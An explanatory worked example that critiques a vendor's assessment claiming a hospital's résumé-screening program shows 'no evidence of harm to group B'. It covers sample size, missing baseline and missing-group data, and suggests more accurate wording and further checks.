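Suppose a hospital has used the résumé program since January. In September, the vendor sends it an assessment with the conclusion "no evidence of harm to group B". The assessment covers March to June, when 300 people applied. Version 3 of the program forwarded 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 26 of 60 from group B, and the other 40 applicants didn't state their group. The impact ratio is 0.87, the difference isn't statistically significant, and nobody complained. The hospital switched to version 4 in July.

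The evidence covers who reached a recruiter, not who got a job, so it can't support a claim about harm in general. The lack of complaints adds little, because rejected applicants don't know how the program treated anyone else.

The assessment also has no baseline. If recruiters used to forward 55% of group B, the program has reduced that group's interviews by seven, but if they used to forward 35%, it has increased them by five. The vendor doesn't explain why it left out January and February, so the reviewer should ask for the data from those months.

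The sample is too small to be reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 8 percentage points in group B's favour to 21 points against it. If the true gap were 15 points, a test on a sample this size would fail to detect it about half the time. If all 40 people with missing data belonged to group B and the program rejected them, the ratio would be 0.52.

The reviewer can confirm the 0.87 from the published counts but can't check anything else without the records. In any case, the result is for a version the hospital no longer uses.

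None of this shows that the program is harmful. The vendor could accurately write: "From March to June, version 3 forwarded 43% of applicants known to be in group B and 50% of those known to be in group A. The sample is too small to rule out a large gap, and we did not measure the effect on jobs." Before relying on the program further, the hospital could run version 4 on every application since January and have recruiters judge a random sample without seeing the program's decisions.
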